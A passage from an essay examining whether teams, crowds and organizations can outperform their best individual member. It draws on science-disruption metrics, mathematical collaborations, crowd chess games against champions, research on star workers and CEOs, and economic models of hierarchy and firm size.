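Wu and two colleagues replied the same month. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) objects that 1D gives too much weight to obscure references. Suppose 100 later papers cite a new paper and 90 of them also cite the famous discovery it extends, while another 100 cite only the discovery. Measured against the discovery, the new paper scores (10 − 90)/200, or −0.4. Suppose the new paper also cites nine obscure references, each cited by only ten later papers, all of which also cite the new paper. Measured against each of these, it scores (90 − 10)/100, or +0.8. The average across all ten references is +0.68, even though 90% of the papers that cite the new paper also cite the discovery it extends.

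In an example from Lin and colleagues, a team made a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter at extremely low temperatures, from sodium atoms in 1995, soon after another team had made the first one from rubidium. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on 1D. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 score negative on the standard index, and all but one of those score positive on 1D. So 1D may be good for identifying important papers but not for judging whether they disrupted anything.

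Their defence of the 2019 result is only partial. It shows that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were more likely than solo authors to write strongly developmental papers (those in the bottom 5% of the standard index), but it doesn't show that solo authors were more likely to write highly disruptive ones. The claim that large teams develop existing work therefore seems to have survived the criticism better than the claim that small teams disrupt it.

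Neither measure accounts for how hard a problem was. Developing somebody else's idea can require great skill, as in making the sodium condensate, which helped win a Nobel Prize, while an easy but novel observation might start a new field. Prizes may be a better sign of depth, and Huang and Xie report that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. But a few enormous collaborations can distort such an average. One paper with 1,000 authors would add about two to the average of the 468 Nobel papers Huang and Xie used to test the measures.

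### Three collaborations in mathematics

Mathematics makes it easier to see what each person contributed, because a proof shows which results depend on which others.

The first Polymath project began in 2009, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, nobody can fill a fixed share of the cells, however small, without completing a line. Gowers asked people to post ideas before working them out. In about six weeks, 27 people wrote some 800 substantial comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

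Gowers chose the problem and suggested an approach, but the final proof took a different route. He, Terence Tao and a few other strong mathematicians did most of the work. They didn't divide up the main argument in advance, although a parallel discussion on Tao's blog worked out small cases of the problem. The published proof is under 50 pages, so one expert can check it and could probably have found it too, since Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved the theorem by other methods in 1991. The project is therefore better evidence that a group can work fast than that it can solve problems its best member couldn't.

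The classification of finite simple groups is much stronger evidence of that. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers above 1. Roughly 100 mathematicians proved that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof took several decades and fills more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles.

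A few people supplied much of the strategy. Richard Brauer proposed in the 1950s that mathematicians could identify a simple group from a small part of its structure. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof covering all groups with an odd number of elements. Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan for the rest in 1972, and Michael Aschbacher then proved many of the hardest parts. The plan divided the possible groups into cases, so people could work on different cases and rely on one another's theorems without repeating the proofs.

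Probably no one could have written the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups alone. At 50 pages a year, a fast pace for work this difficult, 10,000 pages would take 200 years. The proof was also hard to check. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one large case still had a serious gap. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it only in 2004, with more than 1,200 pages. A team that relies on results nobody has read in full can believe it has solved a problem when it hasn't.

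The Equational Theories Project, which Tao proposed in 2024, avoided this difficulty by having a computer check everything. Participants asked whether an operation that obeys one algebraic law must also obey another. For instance, averaging two numbers obeys x·y = y·x, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. But it doesn't obey (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). Averaging 0 with 4 and then the result with 4 gives 3, while averaging 0 with the average of 4 and 4 gives 2. This one example proves that the first law doesn't imply the second.

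With 4,694 laws there are 4,694 × 4,693 such questions, or 22,028,942. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants answered all of them. Software settled the great majority, and people invented new constructions for cases it could not settle. Every question was separate, so the work was easy to divide. One answer also often settled many others. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

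Someone who answered one question a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed 184 years to answer all 22 million questions, though a single person with good software could have gone much faster. The participants also wrote every proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so they could use a stranger's proof without understanding it or trusting its author. Computer checking makes an answer almost perfectly demonstrable, and it probably reduced the work of coordinating as well. But the project mostly achieved throughput, since few of the questions were hard.

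### When a problem can't be split

The classification shows how a group can get past Grace's limit. Each step was within somebody's reach, and once a mathematician had proved a theorem, others could use it even if they couldn't have discovered it. Aschbacher might have proved every step himself if he had lived forever. But careers are limited, so a group that produces results fast enough can solve a problem that is too deep for any of its members to solve in a lifetime.

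Even when a team splits up a problem, somebody still has to solve its hardest step. In 1986, Kenneth Ribet showed that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from part of another conjecture, and Andrew Wiles then worked on that part almost entirely alone for seven years. Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but Nicholas Katz found a gap while checking it, and Wiles needed another year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to fix it. Other people made the problem approachable and caught a serious mistake, but the central work seems to have been a series of dependent steps that Wiles could hardly have divided among a team.

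Colleagues can help with a step like this by trying other approaches, pointing out errors or mentioning a technique from another field. Such a technique occasionally turns a level 10 step into a level 9 one. But if nobody finds an easier route or a way to split the step, Grace is right that the group will be stuck where its best member is.

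## What happens when a crowd or a team plays one champion?

A move in chess or Go is an example of a step that a team can't split up. Each member can analyse a different option, but the team has to choose one move, and it can't plan the next in much detail until the opponent replies. Games also make it unusually easy to compare a group with an individual, because teammates are supposed to share a goal, the rules determine who won, and chess players have ratings that measure their individual strength.

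If a player's rating is d points below an opponent's, that player's average score over many games should be about

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players should each score 50%, a player rated 200 points lower 24%, and a player rated 400 points lower 9%.

Several famous players have each played one game online against "the World", a team that anyone could join. The World played whichever move received the most votes.

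| Opponent | Date | Players on the World's team | Official coaches | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | June–October 1999 | about 50,000 | 4 | 62 | Kasparov won |
| Viswanathan Anand | 2024 | 68,969 | 4 | 24 | Anand won |
| Magnus Carlsen | April–May 2025 | over 143,000 | 5 | 32 | Draw |
| Levy Rozman | September–November 2025 | 225,054 | 2 | 41 | Rozman won |

### Kasparov against the World

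Kasparov was the highest-rated player in the world when Microsoft organized his game against the World Team. Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999) describes the rules. Four teenage coaches suggested moves, and people could vote for one of these or for a move of their own. Kasparov moved every other day, and voters had 18 hours to respond.

Many of the votes were bad. According to Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, more than 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and on one occasion 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Even so, Kasparov said he gained a decisive advantage only after move 51 and had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career. Another former champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an earlier World team that was much less well coordinated.

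Much of the coordination in 1999 came from one coach, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush. She read the World's online forum, exchanged analysis with grandmasters, and published a tree of possible moves and replies so that people didn't waste time on ideas others had already refuted. In Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999), she estimates that casual voters cast 90–95% of the votes, so the forum's analysis could affect the game only if somebody passed it on in a form these voters would follow.

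The best ideas came from several people. Krush had prepared the World's tenth move, which was new to chess and which Kasparov called great. The Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman proposed the 18th. An anonymous forum member first suggested the 26th, while Krush and others were focusing on a different move.

Voters followed Krush's advice on 53 of the first 57 moves, according to Bean's *Chess Dispute*. One exception was move 51, when they chose another coach's suggestion. A forum member claimed to have swung that vote by voting repeatedly under different email addresses. To test whether this was possible, another member cast about 250 votes for a move that gave away the World's queen, and that move finished among the top five.

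On move 58, a delayed email held up Krush's recommendation, and Microsoft never posted it. Forum members had concluded that one of the two main options lost. Two of the other three coaches, who didn't follow the forum, recommended that option, and it won the vote. Angry forum members then organized a protest, and 66% of the next vote went to a move that gave away the queen. Microsoft disqualified the move, and the World resigned soon afterwards. So even in a game, we can't always assume that everyone on a team wants to win.

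Nielsen argues that the World's team was stronger than any of its members. A chess player named Steven objected in the comments on Nielsen's essay that Krush and Khalifman deserved the credit and most others only had to follow them. He put Krush 300 to 400 points below Kasparov and Khalifman about 150 points below. By the formula above, Krush would score 9–15% against Kasparov and Khalifman about 30%.

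The team's performance was remarkable if Krush was its best member, but less surprising if Khalifman was, since he won the International Chess Federation's world championship while the game was going on. The team may still have played better than Khalifman would have alone, because other people found strong moves too. But any gain probably came from the people who analysed the game, not from the thousands who only voted.

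### Anand and Carlsen

Chess.com revived the idea in 2024 with Anand, a former world champion. He won in only 24 moves, as Green reports in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*. None of the World's four coaches held the full grandmaster title, and they seem to have given less guidance than Krush had. For Carlsen's game, *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* promised regular analysis, closer to the style of 1999.

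Carlsen was the top-ranked player in the world, and Chess.com predicted in *Announcing*, its notice of the match, that he would "almost definitely" win. One of the five coaches, Benjamin Bok, was a full grandmaster. The pieces started in a shuffled arrangement, so neither side could rely on memorized openings, and voters had 24 hours for each move. They cast 508,000 votes in total, TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. That is about 16,000 per move, so only about one in nine registered players voted on a typical move.

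A vote can filter out a lot of bad play. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves, as Steven pointed out in his comments on the Kasparov game. If 40% of voters choose the same sensible move and the other 60% choose at random among the remaining 29, each of those moves gets about 2% and the sensible move wins easily. A mistake is dangerous only if many voters make the same one. On the fifth move against Carlsen, 35% of voters chose to attack with a bishop, which would have lost a piece. An exchange of knights beat it by only about 700 votes.

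Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, writing as Fischwitsch in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, says that the bishop move led the early voting until discussion in the game's chat turned people against it. Because early votes tended to attract later ones, the coaches and active members began to agree on good replies before Carlsen had moved, so that they could vote for them immediately. They also discussed which moves to avoid, and spread the message with analysis and jokes. On move eight, they stopped a tempting pawn advance by about 600 votes.

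Four moves later, the same pawn advance came up again and won the vote, despite the team's efforts to stop it. Mattson considered it a serious positional mistake. Carlsen was pleased when he saw it, but later decided it was a good move, so it isn't clear that the World would have done better by always obeying its coaches. Carlsen said the World never gave him a chance after the opening, and the game ended in a draw when the World forced a repetition of the position. Players in the chat seemed split between taking the draw and playing on at the risk of losing, according to Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025).

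### A larger crowd loses to a weaker player

Later in 2025, an even larger crowd lost to a much weaker opponent, Levy Rozman, a popular chess teacher on YouTube. Rozman is an International Master, one rank below grandmaster. The crowd also had the white pieces this time, a slight advantage.

As TarjeiJS recounts in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, the voters often ignored advice. The two coaches recommended a quiet move on move 15 or 16, and the World narrowly avoided a bad pawn advance, but played it on the next move. The coaches then rallied support for a creative reply, which won by 17 votes. But on move 21 the World fell into a trap and soon had to give up its queen to avoid checkmate.

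Both coaches held lower titles than Rozman, whereas Krush and her colleagues had grandmasters helping them in 1999. So the World may have lost because it had weaker advice, because it followed that advice less, or both. The crowd's size, 225,000 people, didn't make up for these weaknesses, probably because many voters shared the same misconceptions.

### How impressive was the draw with Carlsen?

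The draw is weaker evidence than it seems that 143,000 ordinary players can combine into one extraordinary one, because the best players draw with each other very often. Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 of the standard games in their 2018 world championship match. Craig Clawitter, an American master on the World's team, told Michigan Public (*Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown*) that he expected such matches to end in draws because the public has become so much better at chess.

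The World's draw with Carlsen is some evidence that it played at his level, but not much, as a rough calculation shows. *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (Crowther, 2025) lists Carlsen's rating as 2837. A player normally needs a rating of at least 2500 to become a grandmaster, and a player rated 2500 should score about 13% against Carlsen. If all of those points came from draws, this player would draw about a quarter of the games. Suppose a team as strong as Carlsen would draw 60% of its games with him. A draw would then be only about 2.4 times as likely for that team as for the grandmaster rated 2500.

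The slow pace also weakens the evidence, because these ratings come from games that last a few hours. Steven wrote that he could beat some players blindfolded at normal speed but had trouble with equally weak opponents when each side had about a day per move. They could look up openings and move the pieces around while analysing, which reduced his advantage in memory and calculation. TarjeiJS notes in *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants, Breaks All-Time Record* that Carlsen beat a crowd of Norwegians on prime-time television in 2014. That crowd had much less time to discuss its moves, although it may also have been weaker in other ways.

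Computers could also have helped. In 1999 both sides used chess programs, and Krush credits them with an important defensive idea. Kasparov also had human advisers, so he wasn't really playing alone. Chess.com's *Site Playing Rules* forbid chess engines in games decided by vote but allow books, opening databases and discussion within the team. The announcements of the Carlsen and Rozman games mentioned no exception. But Chess.com could hardly have enforced the ban on everyone who analysed the game at home. The 35% of voters who chose a move that would have lost a piece on move five presumably weren't using an engine, but one person who was could have posted its suggestion in the chat as their own idea.

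To show strong synergy, the World would have to play better than its best member, who was perhaps Bok or some stronger player among the voters. Even a convincing win over Carlsen wouldn't show that, because he wasn't on the team. A grandmaster with a day for each move might well have drawn against Carlsen without the crowd's help. If so, the draw shows that the crowd didn't do much worse than its best member, which is still an achievement because the team almost lost a piece on move five. Likewise, the World could have lost to Kasparov and still have played better than any of its members would have alone.

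A proper test would have Bok play many games alone against the same opponent, at the same pace, and compare his results with the crowd's. Takuya Obata and his colleagues did something similar with a computer program for shogi, or Japanese chess. They reported in 2010 that several slightly randomized copies of the program could beat a single copy by voting on each move. Since the copies were about equally strong, the group played better than its best member.

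The person who chooses between suggestions doesn't need to be as strong as the advisers. Starting in the 1980s, the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer, an amateur chess player, had two chess programs each propose a move and chose between them. By his account, the combination was stronger than either program alone. In 1997 a version of this system beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5 to 3. Voters who choose between their coaches' suggestions could in principle make a similar gain, but only if they can tell which coach is right on a particular move.

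### Five Go professionals against AlphaGo

In May 2017, five of China's best Go players consulted together in a game against AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. *AlphaGo's next move* (Google, 2017) lists them as Shi Yue, Mi Yuting, Tang Weixing, Chen Yaoye and Zhou Ruiyang. All five held the highest professional rank. Google DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaGo would adapt to their combined style. AI researchers have used a thought experiment about a large company playing Go to discuss the limits of organizations, and this game was its nearest real equivalent.

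The five players lost, and Sputnik International's *Do Not Pass Go* (2017) reports that humans didn't win any of their games against AlphaGo at the event. The team avoided most of the problems that the World had in chess, since it was small, all its members were experts, and they could talk face to face. But they weren't used to playing this way. In remarks published by Google (2017), Chen said afterwards that Go is usually an individual game and that the team format required a lot of coordination.

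Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, lost all three of his own games to AlphaGo that week. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, according to Google's *Day 1* (2017). The close score isn't evidence that he came closer to winning than the team did, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin. When an opponent beats both the best individual and the team every time, the results can't show which of them is better. A match between the five players and Ke Jie would have been more informative.

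## How much of an organization's performance rests on a few people?

The World's chess team in 1999 relied heavily on Irina Krush, and a few mathematicians supplied much of the strategy for classifying the finite simple groups. If most organizations are like this, a firm's successes may come mainly from a few able people, while everyone else helps them get more done. Researchers have tested this by measuring how unequal individual output is and by studying what happens when a star dies, leaves or falls ill.

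### How unequal is individual output?

Psychologists who study work have usually assumed that job performance follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argue that it instead follows a power law, in which most people produce little and a few produce an enormous amount.

An employer depends much more on its best people if output follows a power law than if it follows a normal distribution. Suppose 1,000 employees produce an average of 100 units each. If their output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the best eight produce just over 1% of the total. If it follows the 80/20 rule, a well-known power law, the best 200 produce 80% of the total. The same rule applies within the top group, so the best 40 produce 64% and the best eight about 51%.

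O'Boyle and Aguinis collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and tested whether a normal distribution or a power law fitted each sample better. One sample contained 25,006 researchers who had published in the top five agriculture journals between 2000 and mid-2009, averaging 1.9 articles each. Under a normal distribution, about 35 of them would have published ten or more, but 460 had. No more than 13 members of the US House of Representatives would have served more than 13 terms, but 173 had. The power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields and in 31 of the 42 samples of politicians.

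However, a normal distribution is a weak alternative to test against. With the average and spread of the agriculture sample, it implies that about 23% of the researchers published fewer than zero articles. The test therefore shows that these counts aren't normally distributed, but some other lopsided curve might fit them as well as a power law does.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, reply that the extreme inequality comes largely from the choice of measures. They list seven conditions a measure should meet, such as covering a fixed period, comparable jobs and the full range of performance. Award nominations don't cover the full range. If one of two almost equally good singers is always just above the judges' threshold and the other just below it, the first could collect ten nominations and the second none. In data from workplaces, laboratories,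 athletics and computer simulations, measures that came closer to meeting the conditions fitted a normal distribution better.

Both sides could be right, since ability may be roughly normally distributed while results are very unequal, and a record company earns its money from results. It is hard to settle this with supervisors' ratings, because many firms tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis left such ratings out for that reason.

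Another weakness of the research counts as evidence about individuals is that O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author full credit for each article. If the head of a laboratory wrote one article with each of her ten assistants, she would be credited with ten articles and each assistant with one. Some of the inequality between people may therefore come from the organizations they work in.

### What happens when a star scientist disappears?

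A better way to find out how much colleagues depend on a star is to look at how they perform after losing the star suddenly. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. Ordinary departures can mislead because stars may leave when their field is declining, and their colleagues' results would then worsen even if the stars had never helped them.

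The decline began only several years after the death, and projects already under way did not suffer, according to MIT News. So it seems more likely that the collaborators gradually ran short of ideas the star would have given them than that the main cause was the disruption of losing a co-author halfway through a paper.

If a star had 50 collaborators who each published three papers a year, a loss of 5–8% per person would total 7.5 to 12 papers a year, perhaps as many as the star used to write. But collaborators often work at other universities, so the star's employer would bear only part of that loss.

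Other people in the field may even gain when a star dies. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a later study in which a dead star's collaborators published far fewer articles, while everyone else in the field published 8% more on average. The extra articles were especially likely to be highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the field. Outsiders apparently hesitate to challenge a star who is still active. A star can therefore raise the output of one group while holding back another, so the effect on collaborators alone exaggerates how much the field depends on the star.

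Fabian Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found no such loss among colleagues in the same department. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, including several Nobel laureates, from German universities. Onozuka (2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of Waldinger's study, reports that 13–18% of scientists had lost their posts by 1934. Some departments lost more than half their researchers, while others at the same university lost nobody, and the government dismissed people for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' performance.

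Waldinger used records of all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to follow those who stayed. Losing colleagues did not make them less productive, even when those colleagues were among the best in their subject.

The two findings are compatible because Azoulay and his colleagues studied the star's co-authors, while Waldinger studied colleagues in the same building. An earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* also reports that professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, but not on that of their department. Doctoral students did depend on their department, presumably because they had few contacts elsewhere. So a department that loses its best people may not see the full damage until its next generation of researchers starts work.

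Losing a star can harm a department even given Waldinger's result. Suppose a star writes ten papers a year and 19 colleagues write one each. If the star leaves and the others carry on as before, the department's output falls from 29 papers to 19. On an additive task like this, a few people can account for much of the total without making anyone else more productive.

### Do chief executives matter?

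A chief executive's output is harder to count, so economists look for changes in the firm. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed top managers who moved from one large company to another and estimated how far each firm's decisions differed from its usual pattern under each manager. If a firm borrows more than usual under one manager, and her next firm also borrows more after she arrives, the habit is probably hers. The study found such personal patterns in investment, finance and organization, and they were related to differences in the firms' performance.

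But boards don't choose managers at random. A board that has already decided to borrow more may hire somebody known for borrowing, and the firm might then have changed course under another manager too. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) therefore separated departures unrelated to the firm's situation from the rest. Firms' policies changed no more than usual after the unrelated departures but changed a great deal after the others, especially when the firm had a larger pool of possible successors.

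Fee and his colleagues allow that managers may have some influence. They suggest that the larger pool of candidates helps a board that wants a new policy find somebody suited to carrying it out. But they found no sign that managers take a style with them from one employer to the next, and they argue that the standard statistical test for such styles is unsuitable. One problem with such tests is that a firm's debt tends to drift slowly, so almost any five-year period will differ from the firm's long-run average, whoever is in charge. In the test, that difference may look like the manager's effect.

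When a firm doesn't change after a chief executive leaves for unrelated reasons, that can also be explained in more than one way. A board that was happy with a chief executive who died would probably look for a similar successor, so the firm's policies would stay the same even if the chief executive had decided all of them.

*Do CEOs Matter?*, by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, studied chief executives who spent time in hospital. This avoided the problem of succession, because the same person ran the firm throughout but was less available in some periods. In data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, these absences affected profitability and investment, with larger effects in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend heavily on skilled staff. Firms' performance did not suffer in the same way when other senior executives went into hospital.

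This is the strongest evidence here that firms depend on the person at the top. However, the firms were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen worked, and the head of a company with 30 employees may also be its main salesperson. The study also measures how much firms suffer without a chief executive, not how much they gain from having an exceptional one. A firm may suffer when its chief executive is absent even if many other people could do the job. To learn how much it depends on that person's talent, we would have to compare them with the best available replacement.

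### Stars who change employer

Stars may also depend on their organizations. Boris Groysberg and his colleagues studied analysts at investment banks, who research companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. Their data covered 1988 to 1996. Star analysts who changed employers immediately performed worse, and the decline lasted at least five years, as *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) reports. The effect varied with the kind of move:

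| Kind of move | Change in the star's performance |
|---|---|
| To a weaker firm, or without teammates | Largest decline |
| To a firm of similar quality | Decline for two years |
| To a better firm, or with teammates | No significant decline |

Analysts usually need some luck as well as skill to become stars, so some would probably have declined even if they had stayed. But luck alone doesn't explain why the kind of move mattered. Selection might explain part of it, since stars who expect to do worse may be more willing to accept jobs at weaker firms.

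Groysberg (2011) concludes that the organization often makes the individual successful, rather than the reverse. Analysts who moved with their teammates left behind the old firm's name, its other departments and most of its staff, but their performance did not decline significantly. This suggests a slightly different conclusion, that they may have needed only a few particular colleagues. If so, their work depended on a small group rather than on one person or the whole bank.

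This also makes it harder to say who an organization's best member is. An analyst's record at a good bank partly reflects help she wouldn't have working alone. If we judge the bank against that record, we are partly comparing the bank with itself.

### Can a team have too many stars?

Roderick Swaab and his colleagues argued in 2014 that hiring only stars can backfire. Their data, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Sports Teams May Lose Out From Having 'Too Much Talent'*, came from football's World Cup qualifiers and from ten years of American professional basketball and baseball. In football and basketball, more top players helped a team only up to a point, and beyond that its results got worse. MDedge reports that more talent never harmed teams in baseball, where players depend less on one another.

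Swaab and his colleagues thought that stars compete for status and neglect coordination. They compared teams of stars to a colony of highly productive chickens that fight for dominance and so lay fewer eggs.

Part of this result may come from the statistical method. For basketball, the researchers fitted a parabola, a curve that must turn downwards after it levels off. Suppose teams at five levels of talent, numbered 1 to 5, win 30, 44, 50, 52 and 53 games. More talent always helps, though by less each time. But the best-fitting parabola peaks at a talent level of about 4.3 and then falls, which makes the most talented teams look as if they have too many stars.

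Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021), in *Never Too Much*, retested basketball with a method that fits one straight line to the less talented teams and another to the more talented ones. If too much talent is harmful, the second line should slope downwards. They found no point beyond which more talent hurt, either in the same ten seasons or in a longer series of 64. They didn't re-examine football, so too many stars might still hurt a team there. For basketball, the evidence now favours diminishing returns, meaning that a fifth star may add little to a team that already has four but shouldn't make it worse.

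### How a hierarchy multiplies an expert

Since experts are scarce, an organization can gain a lot by not wasting their time. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, built an economic model of how to do this. Some problems are common and easy, and others are rare and hard. Clients usually can't tell in advance which ones need an expert, so it makes sense for ordinary workers to look at everything first, solve the routine problems and pass the rest up to somebody who knows more.

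Suppose a tax expert can solve 95% of the cases that clients bring, and a junior can solve the easiest 80%. Everyone works 40 hours a week, and each case takes an hour. When a junior gets stuck, the expert needs 15 minutes to explain what to do or to decide that she can't solve the case either. A junior who sees 40 cases a week will ask about eight of them. The expert can answer 160 questions in her 40 hours, which is enough for 20 juniors. In general, if q is the share of cases that juniors can solve and h is the expert's time per question as a share of the time per case, then

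juniors per expert = 1/(h(1 − q))

which here is 1/(0.25 × 0.2), or 20.

| Per week | Expert alone | 20 juniors alone | 20 juniors and the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 40 | 800 | 800 |
| Cases solved | 38 | 640 | 760 |
| Solved cases too hard for a junior | 6 | 0 | 120 |
| Cases nobody could solve | 2 | 160 | 40 |
| Share of case types within reach | 95% | 80% | 95% |

Working alone, the expert spends most of her time on cases a junior could handle and solves only six hard ones. In the hierarchy, she solves 120. The firm solves 760 cases in total, 12% more than the 678 that the same 21 people would solve separately. The gain in real firms may be larger. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, applied a similar model to American lawyers and estimated that hierarchies raise their production by at least 30%.

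The example also shows that an organization can turn small differences in ability into large differences in results. An expert who could solve 96% of cases instead of 95% would solve 0.4 more cases a week working alone, but eight more with 20 juniors. Garicano and Hubbard similarly conclude that hierarchies increase the effect of skill differences on lawyers' earnings.

Although the expert is one of 21 employees, the firm would solve 16% fewer cases without her. It may also depend on her more over time. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg) points out that people who can ask others for help learn less than they would if they had to work alone.

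The model assumes that juniors recognize when they can't solve a case. If they wrongly believed they had solved half the hard cases, the expert would hear about only 80 a week and solve 60, and the firm's total would drop from 760 to 700. Real hierarchies also distort some messages between layers, which is one limit on how large a firm can usefully grow.

Even if the hierarchy works perfectly, it can't solve a case harder than the expert can. Forty cases a week go unsolved, and doubling the firm by adding a second expert with the same knowledge and 20 more juniors would leave 80 unsolved. A second expert who knows different things could solve some of them, but the improvement would come from that person's knowledge, not from the number of juniors.

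The hierarchy can still help the expert with a very hard case if all she lacks is time. With ten juniors instead of 20, she would spend 20 hours a week answering questions and have another 20 hours for the hard case, while the firm still solved 380 routine and moderately hard cases. Over a few months she might finish a case that she could never have fitted in between ordinary clients.

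## Why do firms not grow without limit?

The firm with one tax expert and 20 juniors could double its output by hiring a second expert and 20 more juniors, then double it again. Nothing in that example stops it from employing every tax adviser in the country. The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why one big firm doesn't produce everything.

Coase's answer starts from the cost of using a market. A bakery that buys flour has to find out what mills charge and negotiate a contract with one. If it owned a mill, it could give orders instead. A firm should therefore take over more activities until organizing one more would cost as much as buying the result from somebody else. Coase thought firms would reach this point because owners make more mistakes about where to use staff and equipment as they organize more activities, of more kinds and in more places.

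Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argued that nobody had yet explained why firms do not grow without limit. Suppose two bakeries merge. Headquarters could let each run as before and step in only when that helps, for example to buy flour in bulk. Williamson called this selective intervention. The merged firm could then do everything the two bakeries did and a little more, and the same would be true of each later merger. If selective intervention worked, the largest organization would be at least as good as any smaller one at every task. Whatever prevents it from working therefore also limits how much ability an organization can gain by adding people.

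### How a leader's intent fades

Williamson had offered his own explanation in 1967, which was that orders and reports become distorted as they pass through a hierarchy. He called this "control loss". He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture from one to the next. In one series, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat.

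*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) sets out the simplest version of Williamson's model. Each manager supervises s people, so a larger firm needs more levels. A firm with n levels has sⁿ⁻¹ production workers at the bottom, and orders take n − 1 steps to reach them. Each step preserves a fraction a of the leader's intent. If a is 0.9 and there are six steps, about 53% (0.9⁶) of that intent reaches the workers.

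A worker who carried out the leader's intent perfectly would produce goods worth P after the cost of materials, and one who receives half of it produces half as much. Workers earn w₀, and each level earns β times as much as the level below. Then, almost exactly,

profit = P(as)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀sⁿ/(s − β)

where the first term is sales and the second is the payroll. Suppose each manager supervises five people, 90% of the intent survives each step, P is $150,000 a year, workers earn $50,000 and each level earns 1.5 times as much as the one below.

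| Steps from top to bottom | Production workers | Intent that survives | Sales per worker | Payroll per worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 66% | $98,400 | $71,300 | $17 million |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | $88,600 | $71,400 | $54 million |
| 6 | 15,625 | 53% | $79,700 | $71,400 | $130 million |
| 7 | 78,125 | 48% | $71,700 | $71,400 | $25 million |
| 8 | 390,625 | 43% | $64,600 | $71,400 | −$2.7 billion |

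Supervision raises the payroll from $50,000 to about $71,000 per production worker, but the figure then levels off because each new level at the top adds few people. According to Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, Martin Beckmann reached a similar result in 1960 and concluded that administrative costs alone can't limit a firm's size. The limit comes from falling effectiveness, as sales per worker drop by 10% with each new level until they no longer cover the payroll.

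Mookherjee also gives a formula for the best number of levels:

n* = 1 + [ln(w₀/P) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s/ln(as))]/ln a

Here it gives 7.4. A firm needs a whole number of levels, and seven levels (six steps) earn the most.

The best firm size depends heavily on how much of a boss's intent survives each step. It is 390,625 workers if 92% survives and 6.1 billion, more than the world's labour force, if 95% does. Nobody can measure that percentage to within two points, so the model shows why a limit might exist but can't predict where it is.

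The model also assumes that every manager supervises the same number of people, that the firm can sell any amount at the same price, and that the share surviving each step never changes. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) drops the last assumption. In its simulation, a poorly informed boss asks for the wrong reports and becomes even less informed. Control collapsed in eight of ten runs, each covering 100 decision periods. The paper concludes that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. But an earlier version of the simulation, in which the quality of the answers fell only in proportion to the quality of the requests, never produced a collapse.

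The model also has a more basic problem. The best firm in the table employs 15,625 workers and earns $130 million. By the same formula, 125 separate firms with 125 workers each would together earn $602 million, and the owner of the big firm could earn nearly that much by running it as 125 independent divisions. Williamson conceded in 1985 that his model excludes this possibility only because it assumes that the people at the top manage everything.

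### Who supervises the supervisors?

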